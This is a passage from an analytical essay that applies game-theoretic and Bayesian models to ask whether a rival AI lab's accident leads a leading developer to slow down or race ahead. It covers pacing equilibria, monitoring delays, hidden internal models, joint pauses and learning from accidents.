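When A slows down, B develops at twice A's speed, so A gives up its lead, and a larger lead is more to give up. In the example, A's profit stays flat until B catches up, because B's progress cancels out the benefit of A's own. After that, it grows at a rate of 0.5. If A races instead, its expected profit grows at 0.1 from the start. With a lead of 0.1, slowing down keeps A's profit flat for only 0.2 units of time, but with a lead of 0.4 it stays flat for 0.8 units, and by then discounting has removed most of the benefit of the faster growth.

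A higher hazard makes racing less attractive without making the wait any longer. Racing gives expected growth of only 0.03 when the hazard is 0.97, and none when it is 1. In that last case racing is no better than standing still forever, so A slows down at any margin.

The temptation doesn't depend on these numbers. In proving Theorem 1, Fudenberg and Koh show that for any hazard that rises with distance at a constant or falling rate, widening the gap in the pacing equilibrium can switch the leader from slowing down to racing, but never the reverse.

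The speed of B's recovery matters as well as the size of its setback. Suppose the accident limits B's development speed to 0.8, perhaps because a regulator restricts it or key staff leave. A would have to wait longer for B to catch up and would gain more from racing, since its lead would grow, so G* falls from 0.29 to 0.13. The leader is more willing to slow down when the follower can catch up quickly, because joint pacing begins sooner.

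### What each firm expects of the other

When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The choices in the table above are for the case where B paces once it has caught up. If B will race regardless, A gains only a short safe interval by giving up its lead. Fudenberg and Koh work out this case for a leader 0.1 ahead at an effective hazard of 0.9. Slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing throughout.

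A's decision therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to pace. Suppose A finds out only when B draws level, and goes back to racing if B races. With a margin of 0.1 and a hazard of 0.9, slowing down is worthwhile if A thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that B will pace. At a margin of 0.2 the figure is 48 percent, and at 0.29 A has to be certain. If an accident widens the margin from 0.1 to 0.4 and raises the hazard from 0.9 to 0.97, A is more afraid, but it has to be at least 53 percent sure that B will pace, about three times the original threshold.

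An accident may therefore matter most by changing what each firm expects of the other. A has more reason to believe that B will pace if B's managers are visibly shaken, and less reason if A concludes that B is reckless.

The starting level of trust may be low. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. In this account, each of them believes the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI, and each sincerely thinks the world would be best off if his own company won. Such beliefs make it harder to slow down and wait. The account also implies that these companies, unlike the firms in the model, care about more than profit. A company that wants above all to keep a rival from winning has another reason to use the rival's accident to pull ahead. But a company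 that cares about the harm a disaster would do to the public has more reason to slow down than the model allows for.

Firms can also support pacing with a threat. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, two level firms pace until either one stops pacing, and then both race forever. If the hazard never goes above the upper cutoff, this works whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing together at every capability they will pass through. The result holds for many profit functions, not just exponential ones.

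An accident could break such an arrangement even though B did not choose to leave the agreed path. Under a rule that depends only on capabilities, B's setback would start the race. For their agreement to survive accidents, the firms would have to make an exception for setbacks and find a way to tell real ones from faked ones.

### Racing for a while and then pausing

When the hazard builds up gradually with distance, a leader that speeds up after its rival's accident may do best to race for a while and then stop. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which safety work advances at 0.9 and the leader starts slightly above the threshold. The leader races a little further, then pauses while the follower catches up. Both wait for safety work to reach them, and then they pace together. The short race permanently raises the leader's profit, while the extra danger lasts only until the threshold catches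 up.

If the hazard is constant above the threshold, as in the calculation of G*, this plan never benefits the leader. Any gain from slowing down is then largest if the leader slows down immediately.

The leader's distance from the threshold can also determine whether it slows down at all. So far A has been exactly on the threshold, but an accident might show that safety work is less advanced than everyone believed, which would put A above it. Pausing is worse for A there because it has to stop completely and the danger continues in the meantime. With a margin of 0.1 and a hazard of 0.9, A slows down only if it is no more than about 0.024 above the threshold. If the accident shows that the threshold is 0.05 lower than A thought, A races for good unless its estimate of the hazard also rises to about 1.16. Learning that safety work is behind can therefore make A speed up, even if learning of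 a greater hazard would have made it slow down.

### Hidden models

Firms in the basic model can always see each other's capabilities, but real companies use AI models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that an internal model may be more capable than any the public has seen, and that the first company to reach transformative capabilities internally gains a compounding advantage in research.

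Fudenberg and Koh add this by letting each firm hide its progress for a fixed lag L, after which it deploys the model. Only deployed models earn profits or create risk. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret for a time L before its rival notices, by which time it has built a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then races too, but the lead is permanent.

The effect of the lag depends on the hazard. Below the lower cutoff, pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag. At or above the upper cutoff, it can be an equilibrium at any lag. Between the two, it is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With the example's values and a constant hazard, the longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium is 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, 0.61 at 0.9 and 1.07 at 0.97. An accident that makes both firms more afraid therefore allows them to keep pacing with more secrecy. Racing together remains an equilibrium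 at every lag.

These results apply to firms that start level, so they don't show how a lag would affect a firm that is already ahead. An accident could also change the lag itself. Pacing becomes easier to sustain if an investigation at B leads both companies to show outsiders their internal models, and harder if companies respond by guarding their models more closely. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that companies legitimately fear that disclosures will leak to competitors.

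Outside evaluators can reduce this conflict. Amodei proposes that every leading company give a team from an organisation such as the research group METR the same kind of access as its employees. He has committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators who reported on internal progress would shorten or remove the lag.

### Does the temptation survive other assumptions?

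The temptation to press ahead depends partly on profit growing exponentially with the lead. Each further step ahead in this model raises the leader's profit by the same percentage, so the leader always gains from extending its lead. The race has no finish line or winner. In Gan's model, labs instead compete for a commercial prize, and a lab's chance of winning depends on how much earlier than its rivals it finishes. With two labs, one that is six months ahead has a 61 percent chance of the prize. Another six months adds 10 percentage points, but going from 24 months to 30 adds only 5. A leader that is already far ahead has little to gain from a rival's accident in such a contest, so a wider lead could eventually weaken the temptation.

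In the pacing pattern, the follower also always chases at full speed. A badly damaged follower might leave the race instead, as firms can in *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh. In Gan's model, labs may slow down or speed up when a competitor holds back. In a close race between three labs, the other two slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab has at stake apart from it, and speed up if the prize is less than that.

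A more serious objection is that a leader may be able to slow down without giving up its lead. Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same top speed, so a leader that slows down always loses ground to a follower that keeps racing. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the United States' advantage over China in computing power for AI at about nine to one, and argues that this advantage, more than a lead of a few months, lets the United States slow down and stay ahead.

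*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result for a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from picking up the leader's ideas, but this source runs out as the gap closes. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six. If the leader only slows down, it can stay ahead indefinitely by putting less than 1 percent of its computing power into capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed.

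In Gan's model, however, the follower also poses a danger, which Fudenberg and Koh leave out. It learns about safety at half the leader's rate. When both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader slows down as much as it can without losing its lead, the chance falls only to 72 percent, because the follower nearly catches up at a high level of capability. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months and then goes at full speed, the chance falls to 29 percent. If the follower picks up ideas only half as fast, the leader can pause for 15 months and the chance falls to 18 percent.

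These figures show that a wider margin gives a leader more room to pause, but Gan does not ask whether the leader would want to pause. That room also grows more slowly than the gap. In Gan's simpler formula, which holds the follower's own research speed constant, an accident that doubled the capability gap would extend the 12 months to only about 16, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy.

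Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms know the hazard exactly and agree on it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can change its risk only by changing its speed. The calculations above also assume that the accident raises the estimate from 0.9 to 0.97.

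If the firms disagree about the hazard, A's own estimate determines whether racing is worthwhile for A. B's estimate matters only because B must be willing to pace once it catches up, which in the example requires an estimate of at least 0.5. A can therefore still slow down if B's accident alarms A but B dismisses it as bad luck, whereas a leader that is 0.4 ahead keeps racing if the accident alarms only B. In the one-shot model, by contrast, the follower's fear made the leader safer and the leader's own fear had no effect.

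Finally, the safety threshold rises at a speed that nobody in the model can change. When safety work moves faster, a firm gives up less growth by pacing. If lessons from the accident raised the speed from 0.5 to 0.55, the upper cutoff would fall from 1 to 0.9, and A would slow down at any margin, even if it were no more afraid than before.

Gan's racing labs respond to better safety research in the opposite way. If each month of research produced 25 percent more safety knowledge and the labs kept the same speed, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. A month of delay is worth less to them because there is less danger left to remove.

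Safety work may also depend on capability. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour safety researchers needed to study. If so, a leader that stopped too early would hold back the threshold as well as its own progress.

Safety research also needs computing power, which a lab can take from capability research or from its services to customers. Gan (2026) compares the two options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Taking computing power from customer services does not change when new capabilities arrive. In the baseline case, a lab that does this mostly in the early stages lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. A leader whose rival has had an accident could tolerate losing some customers for a while, so it could use its wider lead for safety without slowing development.

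## Dynamic theory: when the rival stops and the leader can stop too

In the previous section, a leader that slowed down always lost some of its lead, because the follower kept advancing. But an accident can also take the follower out of the race, temporarily or permanently. The leader can then stop and still be ahead, so its choice depends on what it would gain by continuing alone.

### Patent races

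Economists studied a similar choice in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery takes the reward. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show that even a tiny head start can end such a race. In their model, two firms pay a constant cost for research, and a firm with more experience is more likely to make the discovery at any moment. The prize would repay one firm working alone, but not two firms that both work until the discovery.

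The firm with the head start is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. At that point the follower would still lose money by continuing, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the beginning to avoid the expense, even though it might have won by luck.

A follower behaves differently when it has a way to get ahead. In one of the paper's models, it can get ahead because each firm sees its rival's effort only after a delay. In each period a firm can do nothing, advance one step at low cost, or advance two steps at more than twice that cost. The first firm to complete a set number of steps wins. Near the finish, the firms behave as follows.

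| Gap | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fast | Fast |
| One step | Fast or slow, at random | Fast or gives up, at random |
| Two steps or more | Slow | Gives up |

A follower two steps behind can't catch up in one period, because the leader will advance at least one step. At best the follower will be one step behind, where its expected profit is zero, so it would gain nothing by spending to advance.

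Suppose the prize is worth 20, a slow step costs 1 and a fast double step costs 4. Two level firms four steps from the finish both go fast, finishing in two periods and spending 16 in total. If an accident then sets one of them back by two steps, that firm gives up, and the other goes slow, finishing in four periods and spending only 4. An accident that removes a firm's one-step lead has the opposite effect, because the firms are then level and both go fast.

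Effort is highest in a close race because an extra step can change who wins. Near the finish, moving from a tie to a one-step lead is worth at least half the prize. A firm already two steps ahead gains only a slightly earlier reward by hurrying.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a similar result for a race without luck. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects its behaviour, if at all, only in the first stage.

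In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a thesis that covers the joint work with Harris, Vickers (1985) explains that the lead needed to make a rival give up depends on how much each player values the prize, how impatient it is and how efficient its research is. An accident that made B's research more expensive could therefore drive B out even if B lost no capability. Vickers also describes races in which one player mainly wants to stop the other from winning, and finds that this motive gives that player a strategic advantage. In the terms used earlier, a rival with high enmity is harder to drive out.

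When progress is uncertain, the follower may keep going. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. In one of the models in Vickers's thesis, the prize goes to the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead. Both players work hard while they are close. Once one has a lead, both reduce their effort markedly but neither stops, and the leader will very probably win. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a paper on contests with random progress, groups *Racing with Uncertainty* with models that show increasing dominance, meaning that the follower tends to fall further behind.

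In all these models, an accident that clearly puts one firm behind slows the race. The main reason to hurry is to beat the rival, and that reason disappears once the rival is far behind. The leader in the previous section had another reason to hurry, because it earned more with every step.

The follower's decision to quit also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were large enough to repay two firms for racing to the end, a small head start would not drive either of them out. A company that expects AI to be worth trillions of dollars may therefore stay in the race after an accident that would have made it quit a race for an ordinary patent.

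### When the survivor stops

Patent races contain no danger, so their leaders slow down only to save money. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026, revised August 2026) adds a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The two firms start level and develop at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops keeps earning profits from what it has built, although its rival's further progress reduces them. The risk of disaster comes from advancing the frontier, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

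Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops cannot restart, because rebuilding its teams, infrastructure and organisation would be costly.

Suppose B has stopped for good and A is still developing. A small advance raises all of A's future profits by some percentage but also risks losing them all. A should therefore stop when the percentage gain from a unit of progress has fallen to the hazard, which is the chance of that loss per unit of progress. A's discount rate doesn't matter, because the gain and the risk apply to the same future profits.

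How far B has advanced can affect where A stops. In the model, A's percentage gain from advancing never falls as B becomes more capable. If it rises, an early halt by B lets A stop earlier too.

The following example is not from the paper. Let each firm's profit be its share of total capability, so that A earns

t_A / (t_A + t_B)

where t_A and t_B are the two firms' capabilities. A's percentage gain from a unit of progress is then t_B / [t_A(t_A + t_B)]. With a constant hazard of 0.1, A stops when

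t_B / [t_A(t_A + t_B)] = 0.1

If B halts at a capability of 2, A's stopping point is about 3.6. At 3, A's profit would still grow at a rate of 13 percent per unit of progress, which is above the hazard, but at 4 the rate would be only 8 percent, which is below it.

| B halts at | A stops at | A's final share of profits | Chance of disaster, from the start of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 24% |
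| 2 | 3.6 | 64% | 30% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 58% | 34% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 50% | 39% |

If neither firm has an accident, both stop at 5. At that point, A would stop even if it were sure that B would never advance again. A also knows that if it stops, B will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh show that no pair of firms goes past this point when each can immediately see what the other does.

An accident that forces B out at 2 therefore makes A stop at 3.6 instead of 5. If the accident also raises A's estimate of the hazard to 0.15, A stops at 2.8, and with an estimate of 0.25, A stops immediately. In this example, the margin effect and the risk effect both increase A's incentive to slow down. If A already had a capability of 4 when B halted at 2, it would stop at once even with the hazard at 0.1.

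### Why the result reverses

In the previous section, a large setback for the follower could make the leader race permanently. The result here is the opposite because of two assumptions.

One is that B never resumes, so A keeps its whole lead after it stops. If B were still chasing, A would have to give up its lead to slow down, and a larger lead would mean more to lose.

The other is how profit depends on a firm's lead. A firm that already has 64 percent of a fixed market has less to gain from another step than a firm that has 50 percent. In the previous section, each step raised the leader's profit by the same percentage however far ahead it was. Fudenberg and Koh find that in that case the survivor stops at the same point wherever its rival halted.

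If profits have this form, a rival's exit can even make the leader start racing. In the previous section's example, A led by 0.1 at a hazard of 0.9 and slowed down because it expected B to catch up and then pace alongside it. If B instead halts permanently, A's profit grows at 1.0 if it paces and at 2.0 if it races, and subtracting the hazard reduces the racing figure to 1.1. A therefore races, as it would at any hazard below 1, whatever its margin over B.

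The size of the market matters as well as A's share of it. If each unit of progress also enlarged the whole market by 5 percent, A would stop at 5.4 instead of 3.6 after its rival halted at 2. If it enlarged the market by 10 percent or more, A would never stop, because that growth alone would match or exceed the hazard. This seriously limits the comforting result, because AI companies expect better models to create new uses as well as take customers from competitors.

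A third assumption is that stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that depends on the most advanced system built so far and persists after development ends. A firm would then stop when its percentage gain had fallen to

λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ is the hazard it already lives with, λ′ is the amount that another unit of progress would add, and r is its discount rate. If r is 0.1, λ is 0.1 and λ′ is 0.02, a firm stops when its gain falls to 10 percent. Suppose an accident shows that existing systems are twice as dangerous as the firm believed, so that λ is 0.2, while λ′ stays the same. The firm now continues until its gain falls to 6.7 percent. It expects to lose its future profits sooner whatever it does, so it has less reason to protect them.

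Whether an accident slows the survivor may therefore depend on what it reveals. Learning that the next step is dangerous gives the survivor more reason to stop, but learning that current systems are dangerous can give it more reason to continue, unless firms can also withdraw those systems.

### A pause that the rival announces

After an accident, B is more likely to announce a pause than to leave the race for good. A can treat the pause like a permanent halt only if it can see that B has stopped and expects B not to start again.

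Fudenberg and Koh study the first condition by letting each firm learn of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that has stopped falls behind while the danger continues. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

They give a formula for the longest average delay that rules this out, for firms whose profits grow exponentially and whose hazard is high enough that each would stop if the other did. It is

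(λ − α + β) / (rα)

where α, β and r have the same meaning as in the previous section. With the paper's values of α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the longest delay is 7 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and 15 at a hazard of 1. As with hidden models in the previous section, greater fear makes up for poorer monitoring.

When news of a stop travels faster, each firm is instead tempted to wait for the other to stop first, because the second to stop ends up slightly ahead. Development therefore goes past the point where both would have stopped with perfect information. The expected overshoot is proportional to the delay in the news, because the second firm gains only the progress it makes before it hears that the first has stopped.

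B's accident could end this standoff. If the damage forces B to stop, A no longer has to stop first and only needs to confirm that B has stopped. This may be the most useful way a survivable accident helps coordination, but it works only if B has actually stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh suppose that some firms will never stop. Each firm is unsure whether its rival is one of these or a rational firm, which stops when stopping is in its interest. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same values, with an average delay of 4.

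| Hazard | Neither ever stops if trust is below | Rational firms are likely to stop if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 34% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 41% |
| 1.0 | 7% | 30% |

With low trust, a firm that stops is too likely to see its rival keep racing, so both firms race until a disaster happens. With intermediate trust, the model has one equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops. With high trust, being the first to stop becomes worthwhile, which limits the chance that two rational firms race forever. At a hazard of 1 and a trust level of 70 percent, that chance is at most 3.4 percent.

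The required trust falls steeply as the hazard rises. Two firms that trust each other at 50 percent could reach either equilibrium at a hazard of 0.6. If an accident raised the hazard to 0.8, they would be in the high-trust range. The accident could also change how much the firms trust each other. A pause that costs B money is some evidence that B is willing to stop, whereas an accident that followed ignored warnings would suggest the opposite.

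Better monitoring doesn't always help when trust is low. Suppose the hazard is 1 and each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. With an average monitoring delay of 3, rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment. With a delay of 1 they can't, because each would rather keep going briefly and check whether the other has stopped. With a delay of 0.5, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival will respond quickly. An inspection scheme that shortens the delay, but not by enough, could therefore break an agreement that had worked without it.

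This analysis does not cover a pause that is genuine but temporary. In the profit-share example, suppose B halts at 2 and A stops for good at 3.6, but B then repairs the damage and resumes. B would pass A and continue to about 4.5. A's share of profits would fall from 64 to 45 percent, and the extra development would bring new danger. If A had expected this, it would not have stopped at 3.6.

Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on development no longer holds if firms can restart. Threats to resume could then keep a race going past that limit. They could also lead firms to stop earlier, since each would know that breaking the arrangement would restart the race.

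### When the rival resumes

*Agreements Have a Clock*, the November 2026 paper by Gan, gives a sense of how much danger a returning rival could bring. In the paper's scenario, the leading country takes 18 months at full speed to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, and its own development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from an illustrative worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

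A leader that only slows down can stay ahead with very little research. Once the follower draws level, it can rely only on its own research, which at the same capability and date would advance at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader can match that pace with 1.7 percent of the computing power it uses for research at full speed. That is just under 0.9 percent of its total, because research at full speed uses half. If it used 0.5 percent of the total for research and a quarter for safety, it would fall behind after about 20 months.

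The lowest share that keeps the leader ahead until it finishes is 0.85 percent. For the case where the follower keeps racing, the table splits the chance of catastrophe by which country causes it.

| What the leader does | Total chance | Caused by leader | Caused by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 0.85% of computing power on research | 72% | 13% | 59% |
| 2.5% on research | 57% | 24% | 33% |
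| 5% on research and 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| 12-month pause with safety research, then full speed | 29% | 19% | 10% |

Rounding explains the small difference in the fourth row. In the slowest case, the leader takes 47 months to finish and is quite safe by then, but the follower, which learns about safety more slowly, causes about four-fifths of the total risk. The 12-month pause works much better because it comes at the start, while both countries' systems are relatively weak. The leader then finishes quickly, using computing power that kept growing during the pause.

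The results depend heavily on what happens after the first country finishes. Gan assumes that this country ends the danger from both, perhaps by intervening to stop the other. If the follower continues to its own finish, the chance of catastrophe after the 12-month pause rises from 29 percent to 94 percent. It falls to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety at the leader's full-speed rate, and to 47 percent if it keeps its own slower rate but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A leader that wants to use its rival's accident to make the race safer may therefore do more good by sharing safety research than by extending its lead.

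The chance of catastrophe also depends on the length of the race. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, the leader's best single pause would leave that chance at 49 percent.

Gan doesn't model an accident, but some of the calculations show what lasting damage to the follower would do. If the follower's research ran 25 percent slower, the leader could pause for 13.5 months instead of 12, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29 to 24 percent. However, these calculations assume a fixed path for the follower, so it doesn't speed up when the leader pauses or slow down out of caution after its own accident.

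### A joint pause and its clock

If the follower pauses as well, both countries can continue safety research without either losing ground. A joint pause of 12 months leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the leader pausing alone. But a joint pause can last longer, and the chance falls to 7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger.

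A joint pause becomes easier to break as it goes on. Computing power doubles every six months even while research is paused, so the later a country secretly resumes, the faster it will advance. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the visible gap has not changed.

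Gan combines this with a game in which both countries pay for monitoring. Both are better off pausing together than racing, but each would gain most by advancing while the other waits. A shorter catch-up time requires more frequent detection, which costs more. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, monitoring is worth its cost only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is true until month 18.9. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would not agree to pause at all if it cost twice as much.

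An accident that widens the gap could make such an agreement possible. Suppose the two countries have equal computing power and the follower learns nothing from the leader's ideas. If the follower is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement. Gan's formula implies that the follower would have to be at least 11.6 months behind when the pause began. A six-month setback would be just enough, but growing computing power would undo the agreement in less than a month. If the setback left the follower 18 months behind, the agreement could last about five months.

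Deterrence in this game depends on the threat that a country will resume development if it catches the other cheating. That threat is hard to believe if racing is dangerous enough. With the payoffs above, each country thinks a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and resuming is better than waiting. If the chance is 80 percent, as in the scenario where both countries race, the leader would rather keep waiting while its rival advances than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. A frightening accident could therefore make both countries want a pause more while making it harder to enforce at first.

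## Theory of learning: how far a rival's accident should raise perceived risk

The earlier examples assumed that B's accident raised the estimated hazard from 0.8 to 1 in the one-shot model and from 0.9 to 0.97 in the dynamic one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the size of the rise that an accident justifies. That size depends heavily on how often such accidents would happen even if the technology were safe.

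### One accident as evidence

Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new training method is dangerous. A company that uses a dangerous method for a year has a 50 percent chance of an accident, compared with 10 percent for a sound method. In 1,000 such cases, the method is dangerous in 200, and 100 of those lead to an accident. It is sound in the other 800, and 80 of those lead to an accident. The method is therefore dangerous in 100 of the 180 cases that lead to an accident, so after B's accident A should raise its estimate from 20 to 56 percent.

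Now suppose B is also careless, and its carelessness has an independent 40 percent chance of causing an accident whether or not the method is dangerous. The chance of an accident is then 70 percent with a dangerous method and 46 percent with a sound one. Out of 1,000 cases, 508 end in an accident, and only 140 of those involve a dangerous method, so A's estimate should rise to just 28 percent.

An accident at a careless company is weaker evidence because such a company has accidents fairly often even if the method is safe. A dangerous method makes an accident five times as likely if B is careful, but only 1.5 times as likely if B is careless. It would take accidents at four separate companies as careless as B to raise A's estimate to 57 percent, about what one accident at a careful company justifies.

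B's carelessness makes an accident weaker evidence, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from a year without one. If B has no accident, A's estimate should fall to 12 percent whether B is careful or careless, because the chance that carelessness causes no accident is the same with either method.

A leader may slow down if it estimates a 56 percent chance that the method is dangerous, but not if it estimates 28 percent. In the dynamic example, B's setback left A with a lead of 0.4, and A slowed down only if it estimated the hazard at above about 0.947. Suppose the hazard is 1.1 if the method is dangerous and 0.85 if it is sound, which averages 0.9 at the original 20 percent chance of danger. An estimate of 56 percent raises the average to 0.99, so A slows down. An estimate of 28 percent raises it to only 0.92, so A keeps racing.

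Suppose the hazard in the one-shot example is 1 for a dangerous method and 0.75 for a sound one, so that the average is still 0.8. B's accident then raises A's safety level from 0.35 to about 0.48 if B was careful, and to 0.38 if B was careless. Both are well below the 0.60 in the earlier table, which assumed that the accident removed all doubt.

B also knows more than A about its own conduct. If B knows that it took every precaution, it should put the risk at 56 percent, while A, which suspects carelessness, should put it at 28 percent. In the one-shot model, the follower's fear allows the leader to be safer. An accident at a careful follower can therefore help even if the leader misjudges the cause, as long as the leader can see how alarmed the follower is.

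### What makes an accident informative

A credible investigation can distinguish between the two causes. If investigators find that the method failed, A's estimate should be 56 percent, the same as if B had been careful. If they find that the method worked and carelessness alone caused the damage, the estimate should fall to 12 percent, lower than before the accident, because B has then used the method for a year without it failing.

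The finding has this effect only if the investigators could have concluded otherwise. B may want to blame the method, since that makes the accident look like bad luck, while A may want to blame B. If A believes that B would have blamed the method in its report whatever had happened, A should ignore the report and stay at 28 percent. Outside investigators with access to B's records are more convincing because neither company chooses their conclusion.

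How much A should learn from B's accident depends on how similar their methods are. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that its system has the same weaknesses as B's, and would keep its original risk estimate of 20 percent if it does not. If B was careful, the accident raises A's estimate to 38 percent, compared with 56 percent if A were certain the weaknesses were shared. If B was careless, A's estimate rises only to 24 percent.

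A shared supplier can make a rival's accident informative even when the two companies train their models differently. If the fault was in security software that both companies buy, A has the same weakness. But A learns about a narrower risk than it would from a fault in a training method, and once the supplier has repaired the software, A may have little reason to slow down.

A learns less from B's silence when B hides accidents. If B hides half of them, a year with no reported accident should lower A's estimate only to 17 percent, not to 12. Selective disclosure is worse, because a company that reveals only the accidents it can blame on a careless employee gives its rivals almost no evidence about the technology. Fuller disclosure may also reveal how advanced B's system is, with the mixed effects that Emery-Xu and colleagues found.

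### Learning from a rival's trials

If each company can learn from the other's accidents, each has a reason to let the other go first, even before an accident happens. Economists call this strategic experimentation, in which several players decide how much to try something uncertain and all of them see the results. Bonatti and Horner study the version in which players learn from public breakdowns, and note that it fits new technologies that promise to save costs.

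In Keller and Rady's model, each user divides its time between an old machine with a known cost and a new one that may be good or bad. A bad machine breaks down more often than a good one. If it breaks down five times as often, one breakdown raises the user's estimate of the probability that the machine is bad from 20 percent to 56 percent, as in the example above. A user who started at 5 percent would go to 21 percent after one breakdown and 57 percent after two, so one breakdown may not be enough to make the user stop using the new machine.

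Between breakdowns, the estimated risk falls steadily because time without a breakdown is evidence of safety. It falls faster when more users are trying the machine. An accident at B can therefore affect A's learning in two ways. It immediately raises A's estimate, and if B then stops its trials for repairs, A loses half of its new evidence about whether the technology works safely.

The table applies Keller and Rady's formulas to the values in their illustration. The old machine costs 2 per unit of time. A good new machine never breaks down, while a bad one breaks down once per unit of time on average, at a cost of 8 each time.

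| Who decides | Uses only the new machine if the chance that it is bad is below | Stops using it above |
|---|---|---|
| One user who ignores the value of learning | 25% | 25% |
| One user who plans ahead | 40% | 40% |
| Two users, each deciding for itself | 33% | 46% |
| Two users who cooperate | 50% | 50% |

A user who plans ahead accepts more risk, because a successful trial leads to lasting savings. Two users who cooperate accept still more, because each trial benefits both. But when each decides for itself, each runs fewer trials and hopes to learn from the other's. At an estimate of 39 percent, a lone user would use the new machine all the time. Two rivals would each use it about 36 percent of the time, so together they would run fewer trials than the lone user.

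The rivals keep trying up to 46 percent, further than a lone user would go. Each knows that if its own machine survives, the other will become more confident and run more trials, which will benefit both. Keller and Rady call this the encouragement effect and suggest that it would have led the aircraft manufacturers to try lithium-ion batteries earlier, apart from any wish to be first.

A user can also do worse by letting its rival take the risk first. Keller and Rady describe equilibria in which the two users take turns. With the values above, one user tests alone while the estimate is between 48 and 44 percent, the other tests alone from 44 to 33 percent, and below that both use the new machine. At a starting estimate of 46 percent, the user that tests first expects a cost of 1.82 per unit of time, while the one that waits expects 2.00, the same as if it had kept the old machine forever.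 If the early test goes well, the user that waited has to test next while the first one watches.

An AI company that waits for its rival to try a new method also risks falling behind if the method works. Keller and Rady leave this risk out, since the users in their model gain nothing from being ahead. Adding a prize for the leader would weaken the incentive to wait, so companies would run more of the risky trials themselves and rely less on learning from one another's accidents.

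### When waiting brings knowledge

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models a different kind of learning, in which two states compete for a prize while learning about a dangerous technology. Each state's knowledge ranges from level 1 to level 3, with some chance of rising one level each period. A state can wait, or it can deploy any version up to the limit of its knowledge. A version at the limit is more likely to win but carries the full risk of disaster, while a version one level below is safer. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. Waiting is valuable because it gives a state the chance to learn more, but the rival may win in the meantime.

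In this model, greater danger slows the race in steps. The figures below are for an enmity of 0.3, a leader at level 2 and a follower at level 1. Where there is more than one equilibrium, they are for the safest one.

| Full risk of disaster per attempt | Leader | Follower | If the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Deploys at its limit | Deploys at its limit | Both deploy at their limit |
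| About 17% to 20% | Deploys a safer version | Waits | Both deploy at their limit |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Both deploy a safer version |

Whether the leader waits depends on how it expects both states to behave later. Waiting makes the follower more likely to catch up, but this worries the leader less if a tie would make both states careful.

The size of the update matters here too. Suppose the full risk is 30 percent if the technology is dangerous and 10 percent if it is sound. With the original estimate of a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, the average risk is 14 percent and both states deploy at their limit. An accident at a careful rival raises the average to 21 percent, and both can wait, but an accident at a careless rival leaves it under 16 percent, and neither changes its behaviour.

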